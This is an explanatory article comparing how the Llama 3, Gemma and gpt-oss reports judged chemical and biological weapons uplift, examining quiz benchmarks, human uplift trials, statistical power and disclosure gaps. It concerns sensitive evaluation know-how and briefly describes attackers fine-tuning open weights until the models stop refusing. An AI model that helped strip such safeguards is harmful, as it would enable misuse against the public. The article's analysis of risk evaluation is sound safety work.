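# What the Llama 3, Gemma and gpt-oss reports concluded about chemical and biological capability

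## The reports, their conclusions and the kinds of evidence behind them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. Companies that release such models often publish a technical report with them. Several of these reports include a judgement on whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

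Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* in July 2024, on models of up to 405 billion parameters. Google DeepMind published *Gemma 2* in August 2024, on models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* in March 2025, on models of 1 to 27 billion. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, dated 5 August 2025, covers two models of about 117 and 21 billion parameters.

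### Why a release cannot be undone

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block some requests, close a customer's account or switch the model off, but it gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. The licence on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page covers the trained weights and the code for running, training and fine-tuning them (fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples). OpenAI warned that once its own models were released, determined attackers could fine-tune them until they stopped refusing, or train them directly for harm, and OpenAI would be unable to add safeguards or "revoke access".

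A copy can run outside a data centre. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and Google DeepMind designed Gemma 3 for phones, laptops and high-end graphics cards. Google DeepMind says it assesses the risks rigorously before releasing weights because a release is irreversible.

A developer that judges a model harmless and is later proved wrong can withdraw the model if it runs only on the company's servers. If the weights are public, the developer can take down its download page, but copies that other people have downloaded will still work, as will any versions they have fine-tuned. Safety therefore depends on the judgement made before release. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, acknowledged in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* that Meta made this judgement voluntarily, but complained that its tests were limited.

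### What the developers concluded

| Report | Conclusion, in the developer's words | What the conclusion is about | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, July 2024) | "no significant uplift"; "low risk" | People planning an attack with the model, against people with the internet only | Human uplift trial |
| *Gemma 2* (Google DeepMind, August 2024) | knowledge "in these domains is low" | What the model knows | Multiple-choice and other closed questions |
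| Gemma 3 report (Google DeepMind, March 2025) | knowledge "in these domains is low" | What the model knows | Multiple-choice and other closed questions |
| gpt-oss model card (OpenAI, August 2025) | "did not reach High capability" | A threshold in OpenAI's own rules | Question sets, after adversarial fine-tuning |
| gpt-oss model card (OpenAI, August 2025) | "does not significantly advance the state of the art" | Other open-weight models | The same question sets, run on rival models |

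None of the three developers uses the phrase "no meaningful uplift", a common shorthand for findings like these, in the passages where it states its conclusions. The closest wording in the Llama 3 report is in the question Meta set out to answer, which was whether the model could "meaningfully increase" people's ability to plan an attack. Meta reported no *significant* uplift, where "significant" describes the result of a statistical comparison.

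Uplift means how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes the worry that a model might reduce the expertise, time or money a beginner would need for a complex biological attack. In a later framework, Meta made uplift its formal measure and defined its thresholds for weaponization by how much a model contributes to a threat scenario.

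Only Meta's conclusion rests on a measurement of uplift in people. Google DeepMind's conclusion is about what is in the model. OpenAI compared its model with a preset threshold, the High level of its Preparedness Framework, which is the company's set of rules for tracking dangerous abilities. OpenAI's companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), says that a model at that level gives beginners "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards known biological threats, where "counterfactual" means that they would not have had the help otherwise. The tests behind OpenAI's conclusion included adversarial fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model further to see how dangerous an attacker could make it.

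Any one of these conclusions can be true while another is false. A model may contain a great deal of biological knowledge and still give two beginners no measurable help in an afternoon. It may also fall below OpenAI's High threshold and still be the best open-weight model for someone who wants to cause harm. OpenAI recognized this last possibility, so it compared gpt-oss with other open models even after deciding that gpt-oss had not reached High.

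Meta used "no significant uplift" to describe a comparison of scores. After reviewing the results with outside specialists, it also forecast that releasing the model would pose a "low risk". That forecast could be wrong even if all the scores are accurate.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest test to run is a multiple-choice quiz. A harmless question might ask which part of a cell produces most of its chemical energy and offer the nucleus, the mitochondrion, the cell wall and the ribosome as answers. A computer can mark the answers, and random guessing scores about 25%. One public quiz is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that WMDP has 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions, each with four options, and that Amazon's model scored 84% on the biology and 66% on the chemistry.

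The "proxy" in the name refers to a harmless test meant to stand in for a dangerous ability that nobody can test directly. Evaluators won't ask volunteers to produce a weapon to see whether a chatbot speeds them up, so they measure something related and argue about how closely it matches the dangerous ability.

An open-ended test offers no answers to choose from, so someone has to judge what the model writes. For the question "Why does bread dough rise more slowly in a cold kitchen?", a rubric could give one mark for mentioning yeast, one for the gas that yeast gives off and one for the effect of temperature on yeast. Such a test is expert-graded if specialists score the answers, or if a model scores them using a rubric that specialists wrote or checked. OpenAI used a model to score its long-form questions on biological threats. It wrote the questions and rubrics with Gryphon Scientific,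 a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, had an earlier OpenAI model mark the answers, and checked the marking against a biosecurity expert's. Google has used multiple-choice and open-ended questions together to test its closed models. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it took a numerical score from the multiple-choice questions and had specialists assess the open-ended answers qualitatively.

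Troubleshooting questions are closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's version of a test called ProtocolQA has 108 of them. Each puts a serious mistake into a common published procedure, describes the failed result and asks for the fix. A question of this kind might describe a student who loads DNA samples into a gel, switches on the current to pull them through it, and comes back to find the gel empty. The student had connected the wires the wrong way round, so the DNA ran off the near end.

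Solving such puzzles quickly depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from laboratory work and seldom write down. A model that has learned from text should, at least in principle, be weakest there. To test for this knowledge, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out procedures they had personally used, and to change several steps in any that came from a publication, so that no copy existed online. The resulting benchmark, TroubleshootingBench, has 52 procedures with three questions each.

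A score on any of these tests means little without an expert baseline, which is the score that human specialists reach on the same questions. Developers may report the baseline as an average, a percentile or a consensus, and this choice can determine whether a model beats it. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI tested 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%, so a model scoring 50% would beat the median but not the consensus.

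Quizzes, graded answers and troubleshooting puzzles all test a model on its own, and each is a question set: a fixed list of questions with known answers or a rubric. A human uplift trial tests people. For a harmless version, ask forty beginners to plan a rooftop vegetable garden. Half of them get a search engine, the other half get the search engine and a model, and horticulturists mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The estimate of uplift is then a subtraction:

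*uplift = average score with model and internet − average score with internet only*

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had one of Anthropic's Claude models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In the same table, the institute enters "None" for Meta, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama 3 report, where Meta describes a trial with two-person teams and six-hour planning sessions.

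The internet-only group is the most important part of the design, because without it an experimenter cannot tell whether the model helped more than a search engine would have. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticizes an early study by Soice and colleagues (2023) for having no comparison with ordinary web access. Soice and colleagues gave undergraduates access to chatbots and reported a potential for uplift. Mouton and colleagues (2024) made the comparison with 45 participants and found no statistically significant uplift. By late 2024, no study that used internet access as its baseline had found a significant increase in risk.

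That record is weaker evidence than it seems because the samples were small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes some earlier trials, with 8 to 10 participants, as extremely small. With so few people, one unusually strong or weak participant can hide a real effect.

Trials also take a lot of expert labour to mark. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the evaluators recruited 46 technical experts and 32 operational ones. At least two of each kind scored every attack plan, and each plan's score was the average of four to six sets of marks. A 1,273-question quiz isn't marked this way, which partly explains why most of the evidence in these reports comes from question sets.

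### From intention to attack

OpenAI divides the biological case into five stages: ideation (choosing an agent), acquisition (getting hold of it), magnification (making more of it), formulation (preparing it for use) and release (spreading it). Meta's scenarios for Llama 3 had four stages (acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery), which roughly match OpenAI's last four. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that the sequence parallels the ordinary development of a chemical or biological product. Because of this overlap, developers can test models on harmless proxy tasks, but they cannot simply delete the relevant science from a model.

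Most question sets cover only some of the five stages. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench deal with laboratory procedures, so they are relevant to making an agent but hardly to obtaining or releasing one. OpenAI's long-form questions and the multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge that it built with Gryphon Scientific touch on all five stages, but they test them in separate questions. An attacker has to complete every stage in order without being caught. Meta's graders scored the avoidance of detection, which questions about laboratory work cannot measure.

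A hypothetical example shows why it matters how many stages a test covers. If a beginner has an independent 50% chance of completing each of five stages, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A model that raises the chance to 90% at only one stage increases the overall chance to about 6%. A model that raises it to 70% at every stage increases the overall chance to about 17%. A test of only the stage that the first model improves would flag that model but might miss the second.

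### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the risk from a model's abilities, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered marginal risk when it studied open weights. In its *public safety* analysis, the agency called for more research on the marginal risk of making weights widely accessible, and judged that no model then available offered uplift on chemical or biological weapons tasks beyond what anyone could find on the internet.

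The developers' conclusions differ in whether they concern absolute or marginal risk. "Knowledge is low" describes the model's own abilities, so it bears on absolute risk. The comparison of gpt-oss with other open models concerns only marginal risk. Uplift is harder to classify because it is always a comparison, but in Meta's trial the comparison was with the internet rather than with rival models. OpenAI's High level also involves a comparison, because its definition includes the word "counterfactual", although it looks like a fixed threshold.

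Google DeepMind also made a claim about marginal risk, predicting in both Gemma reports that the release would have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape", given the larger and more powerful open models already available. That prediction would hold just as well if the larger models were dangerous and Gemma nearly as dangerous, so it does not imply that Gemma's chemical and biological knowledge is limited.

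## "No significant uplift": the Llama 3 conclusion

Of the three developers, only Meta based its chemical and biological conclusion on a human uplift trial. People wrote attack plans with or without Llama 3's help, and specialists graded those plans rather than the model's own answers.

The trial covered the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) introduced the finished models as Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024.

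### Two people, six hours

Meta put participants into teams of two. Members of low-skill teams had no formal training, while members of moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience in either science or operations. Each team had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. The scenarios pushed teams to deal with restricted materials, real laboratory protocols and the need for secrecy.

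Control teams had only the internet, while the other teams also had Llama 3. Meta set the model up to search the web, read PDFs, run Python code, and use Wolfram Alpha for calculations. The model also had document retrieval, which let it look up passages in hundreds of relevant scientific papers supplied by Meta before it answered.

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored every plan at each of the four stages for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. To reduce disagreement among the graders, Meta used a Delphi process, in which graders typically score alone, see the others' scores, and score again over several rounds. This makes each plan's score more consistent, but it can't make up for having too few plans, because some teams will be better than others however carefully their plans are scored.

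Meta then combined the stage scores into one overall score per plan. This can hide a gain at a single stage. If all four stages counted equally and the model added 12 points at production and nothing elsewhere, the overall score would rise by only 3 points. Meta does not say how it weighted the stages. But an overall score makes sense because an attacker has to get through every stage, and testing one score avoids the false alarms that come from testing dozens.

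### What Meta left out

The Llama 3 report describes the trial in five paragraphs and gives no numerical results. It omits the number of teams, their average scores, the difference between the two groups (the effect size) and a confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. It mentions a preliminary study with a "robust power analysis", a calculation of how many teams a trial needs, but does not say how large an effect Meta designed the trial to detect. It also omits the number of graders and whether they knew which teams had used the model.

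Some secrecy is sensible because the scenarios and plans could help an attacker, but disclosing the number of teams would not. In the same part of the report, Meta does give the size of a similar trial on cyberattacks, which had 62 internal volunteers (31 experts and 31 novices).

*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about such tests, starting with chemical and biological question sets. The standard is meant to let the public learn what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results shaped its decisions. Meta published its report a year before the standard existed, and the standard's initial focus does not include human trials like Meta's. Still, on those three points, Meta explained well what it measured, explained only part of how it ran the trial, and said almost nothing about how the result led to its decision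 to release the model. Such gaps were not unusual. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, no single model report met the STREAM criteria.

### "Meaningful" and "significant"

Meta asked whether the model meaningfully increased people's ability, but answered in terms of statistical significance. A meaningful increase is one large enough to matter, which is a matter of judgment. An increase is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large when the model made no difference.

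An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. None of its numbers come from Meta. Suppose that 20 teams work with the model and 20 without it, and that specialists mark the plans out of 100. Within each group the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the teams with the model score 5 points more on average. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that 5-point difference, is:

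*standard error = 15 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 4.74 points*

For groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.02 standard errors on either side of the observed gain:

*95% interval = 5 ± (2.02 × 4.74) ≈ −4.6 to +14.6 points*

The interval includes zero, so the researcher reports no significant uplift. But the data are compatible with a model that slightly hinders people and with one that raises a plan's score by 14 points, from 50 to 64, since both effects lie inside the interval.

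The researcher could have predicted this. By a standard approximation, a trial has an 80% chance of producing a significant result when the true effect is 2.8 times the standard error. In this trial, that is an effect of about 13 points. If the true gain were 5 points, the trial would fail to detect it about four times in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, the researcher would need about 140 teams in each group.

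It therefore matters that Meta did not report the effect size its power analysis assumed. Meta says the analysis ensured that its sample was large enough, but how large a sample needs to be depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. If Meta planned to detect a gain of 20 points, its trial could easily have missed a gain of 10.

Whether a 10-point gain is meaningful depends on the threshold used. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* sets it at 10% of a metric's range, or 10 points on a 100-point scale. The table below applies that threshold to four invented trials, all with a standard deviation of 15 points.

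| Teams in each group | Observed gain | 95% interval | Significant? | Rules out a gain of 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | −4.6 to +14.6 | No | No |
| 140 | 1 | −2.5 to +4.5 | No | Yes |
| 20 | 12 | +2.4 to +21.6 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | +0.2 to +2.8 | Yes | Yes |

A developer could truthfully write "no significant uplift" about both the trial with 140 teams per group and the 20-team trial with a 5-point gain, but only the first shows that any uplift is small. A reader of the Llama 3 report can't tell which of the two Meta's trial resembles. By contrast, the 1,000-team trial found a significant gain that is too small to matter much.

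### From a planning score to "low risk"

Meta used the scores to forecast a "low risk" that releasing Llama 3 would increase "ecosystem risk" from chemical or biological attacks, and it released the model on the basis of that forecast. It does not define "ecosystem risk", but the term presumably means the overall danger from everything already available, which would make the forecast a claim about marginal risk. Meta also does not report how many specialists reviewed the results before it made the forecast, or whether any of them disagreed.

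The trial supports only part of that judgement. It measured the plans two people could write in six hours, whereas a real attacker could spend months with the model. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are weak evidence of how much a model might help when an experiment fails. A 2025 trial with novices in a real laboratory came closer to measuring that. Releasing the weights also lets people retrain the model, and Meta does not mention giving any team a retrained version. The size of the risk depends too on how many people would attempt an attack, which no planning exercise can estimate.

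The conclusion of "low risk" could still be correct. *llama llama 3 405b*, a commentary on the release, doubts that Meta's safety testing would have caught a problem, but assumes there was none because the model's capabilities were "not that dangerous at this time". On this view, people could expect little harm from what they already knew about models in mid-2024, and the trial adds little evidence.

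Some outside evidence supports that view. In Meta's comparisons, human raters found the 405-billion-parameter model roughly on a par with a version of GPT-4. OpenAI had already run a biological uplift trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* summarizes the result as mild uplift at most, which was no longer significant once OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. That result is ambiguous in the same way as Meta's, but OpenAI disclosed the sample size, so readers can judge how large an effect the trial might have missed.

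Anthropic reversed the burden of proof when it released Claude Opus 4. It switched on stricter protections because the model had done better in its tests and Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" that it would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Given the invented result of 5 points, with an interval from −4.6 to +14.6, a developer who waits for significant uplift would release the model without further measures, while one who has to rule out a large uplift would add protections or hold the model back.

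Anthropic called its step precautionary, and could take it because it runs its models on servers it controls. A company that publishes weights gives up that control, so it has more reason than Anthropic to consider the upper end of the interval before release.

### The case for Meta's reading

One strength of Meta's result is that the teams with Llama 3 also had a library of relevant papers that the control teams had to find for themselves. Any uplift could therefore have come from the library rather than the model. Meta found no significant uplift even with this advantage, so its result is somewhat more reassuring than the same result from a trial of the chatbot alone would have been.

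Meta also found no significant uplift when it analyzed the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models separately, or the chemical and biological scenarios separately. Separating the scenarios could have revealed a large uplift in biology that the combined figures might have hidden if there was none in chemistry.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because smaller groups give noisier results. If the researcher in the invented example looked only at the biological half of the trial, with 10 teams in each group, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would rise from about 13 points to about 19. Several non-significant results would be persuasive if the estimated gains were all close to zero, but Meta does not publish the estimates. It gives model size and type of weapon as examples of its breakdowns but does not mention one by skill level, which would matter most to a reader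 worried about beginners.

The main strength of Meta's study is that it tested people. A score on a question set does not show whether a person could use the answers. Meta's participants had to decide what to ask, notice when the model was wrong and turn its replies into a plan. Unlike most of the evidence in the other reports, a trial can capture these difficulties.

### A 2026 trial that published its numbers

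*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Amazon and Nemesys Insights, July 2026) describes a trial much like Meta's. Amazon tested an unreleased model with people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. In the chemical and biological scenarios, each participant planned an attack as if acting alone with $7,500 to spend.

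The researchers divided the participants in each scenario into three groups. The control group had internet access only, a second group had the model from the start, and a crossover group planned without the model for six hours, then returned on another day to revise the plan with it. This let the researchers measure both help with writing a plan from scratch, which they call generative uplift, and help with improving an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift.

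They also report the group sizes, which were 45, 47 and 45 people for the chemical groups and 45, 45 and 49 for the biological groups. To measure generative uplift in biology, the researchers could compare 49 plans written with the model against 90 written without it. If the plans' scores had the same 15-point standard deviation as in the invented example, the researchers could reliably detect a gain of about 7.5 points, before any correction for multiple tests.

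The researchers added another specialist whenever two specialists grading the same plan differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimated probability. As a result, each plan received four to six ratings. The specialists did not know who had used the model, and the staff who ran the sessions deleted any remark in a plan that would have revealed it.

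The researchers defined "material" uplift in advance. A gain had to be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it had to reach 10% of the metric's range. It had to meet both conditions for generative and for revisionist uplift. A gain at a single stage was enough, so an overall average could not hide a large improvement in production, for example, as Meta's pooled score could.

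Only the radiological scenario met this rule. The biological scenario showed the least uplift of the four. In the chemical scenario, the model helped people improve the operational side of plans they had already written, but not the science. The researchers recorded this as no material uplift.

The paper's rule is strict enough to miss real gains, because it applies to the observed gain rather than the upper end of a confidence interval, and a model that helps only with revision can never meet it. So neither "no material uplift" nor Meta's "no significant uplift" proves that a model is safe. Unlike Meta, the paper reports the gain for each metric, so readers who think the rule is too strict can apply a different one.

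Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, yet neither scenario showed material uplift. This supports Meta's decision to test people, because grading the instruction alone would probably have led to a more alarming conclusion.

The paper also lists the sample sizes and statistical methods of earlier uplift studies with human participants, but the Llama 3 study is not among them. The researchers do not explain the omission, but Meta's account does not give enough detail to fill in either for Llama 3.

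### Llama 4: a test without a stated result

Meta released its next generation of open-weight models, Llama 4, on 5 April 2025. According to the model card on Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* page, the company used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether the model could "meaningfully increase" the ability of malicious actors to plan or carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons. For Llama 3, Meta had asked only about planning.

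The Llama 4 model card does not state that uplift was insignificant or that the risk was low, and it does not specify whether the evaluations involved people or only questions put to the model. It adds that Meta did further adversarial testing for violations of its content policies, but gives no result for that either. By contrast, the card's section on cyberattacks concludes that Llama 4 does not introduce risk that could plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes.

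An uplift result would have been especially useful for Llama 4 because Meta's Frontier AI Framework defines high and moderate risk by level of uplift. Without one, outsiders cannot place Llama 4 on that scale.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, a scorecard from a university centre that studies large AI models, assessed the company's disclosures similarly. It gave Meta one point for naming the risks it considers and another for publishing risk thresholds, but none for disclosing the results of its risk evaluations. That point requires a developer to publish precise figures for most of the risks it names, so even the cyber finding would not have been enough. Meta also got no point for disclosing whether anyone outside the company had evaluated the model before release.

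## "Knowledge is low": the Gemma conclusion and the logic of multiple-choice tests

Meta tested what people could do with Llama 3, while Google DeepMind tested the Gemma models' knowledge and reported the result in one sentence.

### The same sentence in two reports

According to the Gemma 2 report of August 2024, Google tested the models' knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear risks with an internal set of multiple-choice questions, and their knowledge of chemical hazards with a closed-question method developed by Macknight and colleagues. The report concluded, "Our evaluation suggests that Gemma models' knowledge in these domains is low." In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave Gemma 3 the same two kinds of test and reached the same conclusion in almost the same words.

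Google tested Gemma 2 for a broad range of extreme risks, including chemical and biological capability, hacking, persuasion and the ability to copy itself onto other machines. It ran fewer of these tests on Gemma 3, reasoning that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. It kept the chemical and biological tests because Gemma 3 was better than Gemma 2 at science and mathematics.

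*Gemma* (2024), the first Gemma report, does not mention chemical or biological knowledge in its results or its section on responsible deployment. The misuses Google lists there are deepfakes, disinformation and "illegal and disturbing material". But the report contains Google's first "negligible effect" prediction, which therefore came before any finding of low knowledge.

Google had run similar tests before. *Gemini* (2023), its report on an earlier family of closed models, describes more than 360 closed questions about chemical hazards and multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Specialists also judged the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions in each of those last three domains. Google concluded that the models were "unlikely to provide CBRN information that would lead to catastrophic harm", which is a claim about consequences. For Gemma, Google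 reported only the closed questions and claimed only that knowledge was low, which at least kept the claim close to the evidence.

### The numbers behind "low"

To interpret "low", a reader would need the number of questions, the models' scores, people's scores on the same questions, and the score below which Google calls knowledge low. Google gives none of these where it describes the tests, although the Gemma 2 report refers readers to a paper by Phuong and colleagues for its methods.

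Google published more detail about other dangerous abilities. The Gemma 2 report shows that the 27-billion-parameter model solved 34 of 76 easier hacking challenges, compared with 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reached 22 of 45 milestones in self-copying tests. Google could also have published the number of biology questions and the model's score without helping an attacker.

Even a published score would need correcting for lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 45% on questions with four options (an invented figure). If it knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, it will get a quarter of the rest right, so its score *s* is:

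*s = k + (1 − k) / 4*

Rearranging this gives the fraction it knows:

*k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75 = (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.27*

On a 100-question test, about 27 of this model's correct answers come from knowledge and another 18 from guessing, so its 45% score greatly overstates its knowledge of the subject.

A short test gives an imprecise score. If the model scores 45% on 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%, so it might be able to answer anywhere from 14% to 40% of the questions without guessing. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, and the same score there narrows that range to between 23% and 30%.

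The formula also assumes that every answer is either known or a random guess. A model could reach 45% by ruling out two of the four options on 80% of the questions and guessing every answer from the options left. Such a model would be much less useful to someone who asked the same questions without supplying the options.

Amazon published Nova Premier's scores on WMDP, so a reader can correct them for guessing. Its 84% on the biology questions becomes 79%, and its 66% on chemistry becomes 55%. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* also reports that the best models generally score between 40% and 90% on tests of hazardous knowledge. The hypothetical 45% would fall within that range, and a developer could still call it low.

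### Necessary but not sufficient

The Gemma reports do not explain why a low score is reassuring, but Google does in *Gemini 2.5*: the information in such questions is "necessary, but not sufficient to help malicious actors cause severe harm". A model that cannot answer them is therefore less likely to be able to cause severe harm, but answering them correctly does not show that a model is dangerous.

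Google applied this reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored significantly higher than every earlier Gemini on each public biology and chemistry benchmark that Google reported. Google still judged that the model had not reached the critical capability level, the point at which it could significantly help someone with few resources towards a mass-casualty attack. Specialists found many of the model's answers to open-ended questions detailed and accurate, but it did not "consistently or completely" get a user through all the key bottleneck steps.

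If a low score on a multiple-choice test counts as reassurance but a high score is inconclusive, the test can only support the conclusion that a model lacks dangerous capability. Google had other biological evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reported only the multiple-choice result for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

The step from a low score to a safe model needs four assumptions:

1. The questions sample the knowledge that an attacker would need.
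2. The score captures everything the model knows.
3. Search results and documents cannot supply what the model lacks.
4. Further training cannot supply it either.

Nobody outside Google can check whether the questions cover the right knowledge. Google has good reason to keep them private, partly because publishing them could put the answers into later models' training data. But calling the knowledge "necessary" is a strong claim, since many good bakers would fail a quiz on the biochemistry of yeast. If Google's questions were harder than the task itself, a low score would be weak evidence that Gemma lacked the capability. Google does describe the difficulty of its open-ended questions for Gemini, which ranged from ones a non-expert might ask to ones that mostly only a PhD with years of experience could answer. It gives no similar description of the multiple-choice set it used on Gemma.

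What a user needs from the model also depends on what they already know. Suppose a task requires five pieces of knowledge and the model in the invented example has an independent 27% chance of supplying each. The chance that it supplies all five is 0.27⁵, or about 0.14%, so a beginner who relies on it for everything will almost certainly fail. A trained person who lacks only one piece has a 27% chance of getting it from the model. The low score is therefore only moderately reassuring about trained people, though it is very reassuring about beginners.

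The score may also understate what the model knows. Google ran its tests on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, which it had trained to avoid dangerous content. A model that declines to answer a question about a pathogen may know the answer, and Google does not explain how it counted refusals. The format of a question can hide knowledge too. The smallest Gemma 2 model scored 52.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before instruction tuning and 56.1% after. Google guessed that tuned models understand formatted questions better. If so, the earlier score missed some of what the model knew.

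For Gemini 2.5, Google shuffled the answer options over 100 runs of each benchmark and reported the average, because a model may favour whichever option comes first or answer differently from one run to the next. Google mentions no such step for Gemma. Leaked questions, a common worry with public benchmarks, can't explain a low score because they would push it up.

Search and documents pose a bigger problem for the argument, because they let a model use knowledge it does not hold. All but the smallest Gemma 3 model can take in 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough for a user to paste in a whole book. Search raised the scores of the next generation of models, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, one of the larger Gemma 4 models scored 8.7% without search and 17.2% with it, and the largest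 went from 19.5% to 26.5%.

Anyone can find the same web pages without a model, which partly supports Google's reasoning. But Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave "incremental uplift" over open search by pulling together fragmented procedures and filling in gaps. That work depends on reading and reasoning, and a quiz answered from memory is a poor measure of how well a model does it for somebody else.

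Google conceded in *Gemma* that it cannot stop bad actors from fine-tuning the model for malicious purposes. An attacker would need suitable texts and some skill, which rules out many beginners. Google does not describe repeating the knowledge tests on a fine-tuned Gemma 2 or Gemma 3, so its finding applies only to the models as released.

The argument is therefore strongest for a beginner who uses the downloaded model unaltered and asks it questions without supplying any reference material. It weakens as the user becomes more skilled or better equipped.

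### Low compared with what?

"Low" could mean lower than a specialist's knowledge, lower than another model's, or too low to help a beginner. Suppose that on a 100-question test a specialist knows 70 answers, a leading model 60, Gemma 27 and a beginner 3. Gemma's knowledge is low compared with the specialist's and the leading model's, but Gemma knows nine times as many answers as the beginner and so might still help them.

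| Possible meaning | What would support it | What Google published for Gemma 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than specialists | Specialists' scores on the same questions | Nothing |
| Lower than other models | Other models' scores on the same questions | Nothing on these questions, but lower scores than Gemini's in general science |
| Too low to help a beginner | A human uplift trial, or a cutoff that such a trial had justified | Nothing |

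The comparison with other models has the best indirect support. It comes from GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry that isn't about weapons. Google DeepMind gives GPQA Diamond scores for both Gemma generations and for its closed models, and these scores can be corrected for guessing.

| Model | GPQA Diamond score | Share of answers known, after correction |
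|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.3% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.4% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64.7% | 53% |

A model that knows so little graduate-level science probably doesn't know much about the specialized science of weapons either. This makes Google's description believable, especially for the smallest models. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 24.7%, about what guessing would give, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 19.2%, which is below chance. But in each report Google used "low" for a whole family of models, and the highest Gemma 3 score was 42.4%.

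Read strictly, the published sentence shows only that Google considered the results low by a standard it did not state. It supports none of the three meanings. Google never wrote that Gemma knew too little to help a beginner. Readers who conclude this are making their own inference, and the evidence missing for it is the kind Meta at least tried to collect.

### Gemma 4

Google DeepMind released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026), which tests one of the models in an AI agent. The largest version has 31 billion parameters, only slightly more than the largest Gemma 3. It scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 42.4% for Gemma 3 27B. After correction for guessing, the scores are 79% and 23%.

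Some of that gain comes from reasoning rather than knowledge. Gemma 4 has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Google DeepMind labels the Gemma 3 scores "no think" in the model card. Working through a problem can lead a model to an answer it could not have recalled. The distinction hardly matters to someone using the model, because the thinking mode comes with the download.

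GPQA measures general science, and a model could score well on it but still lack the detailed knowledge that matters for weapons. But Google had treated better science scores as a reason to run the chemical and biological tests on Gemma 3, when the largest model's GPQA score had risen 8 points since Gemma 2. The score rose another 42 points between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

Neither the technical report nor the model card for Gemma 4 mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge. Google does not repeat in either document that this knowledge is low, nor does it claim that the release will have a negligible effect on overall risk.

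The closest statements are about content policy. Google's policies aim to stop its models from producing several kinds of harmful content, including instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. Google tested Gemma 4 without safety filters and found "minimal policy violations" in models of every size. This measures how the models respond to harmful requests, so a model that knows a great deal about pathogens but reliably refuses to discuss them would do well, even though anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away.

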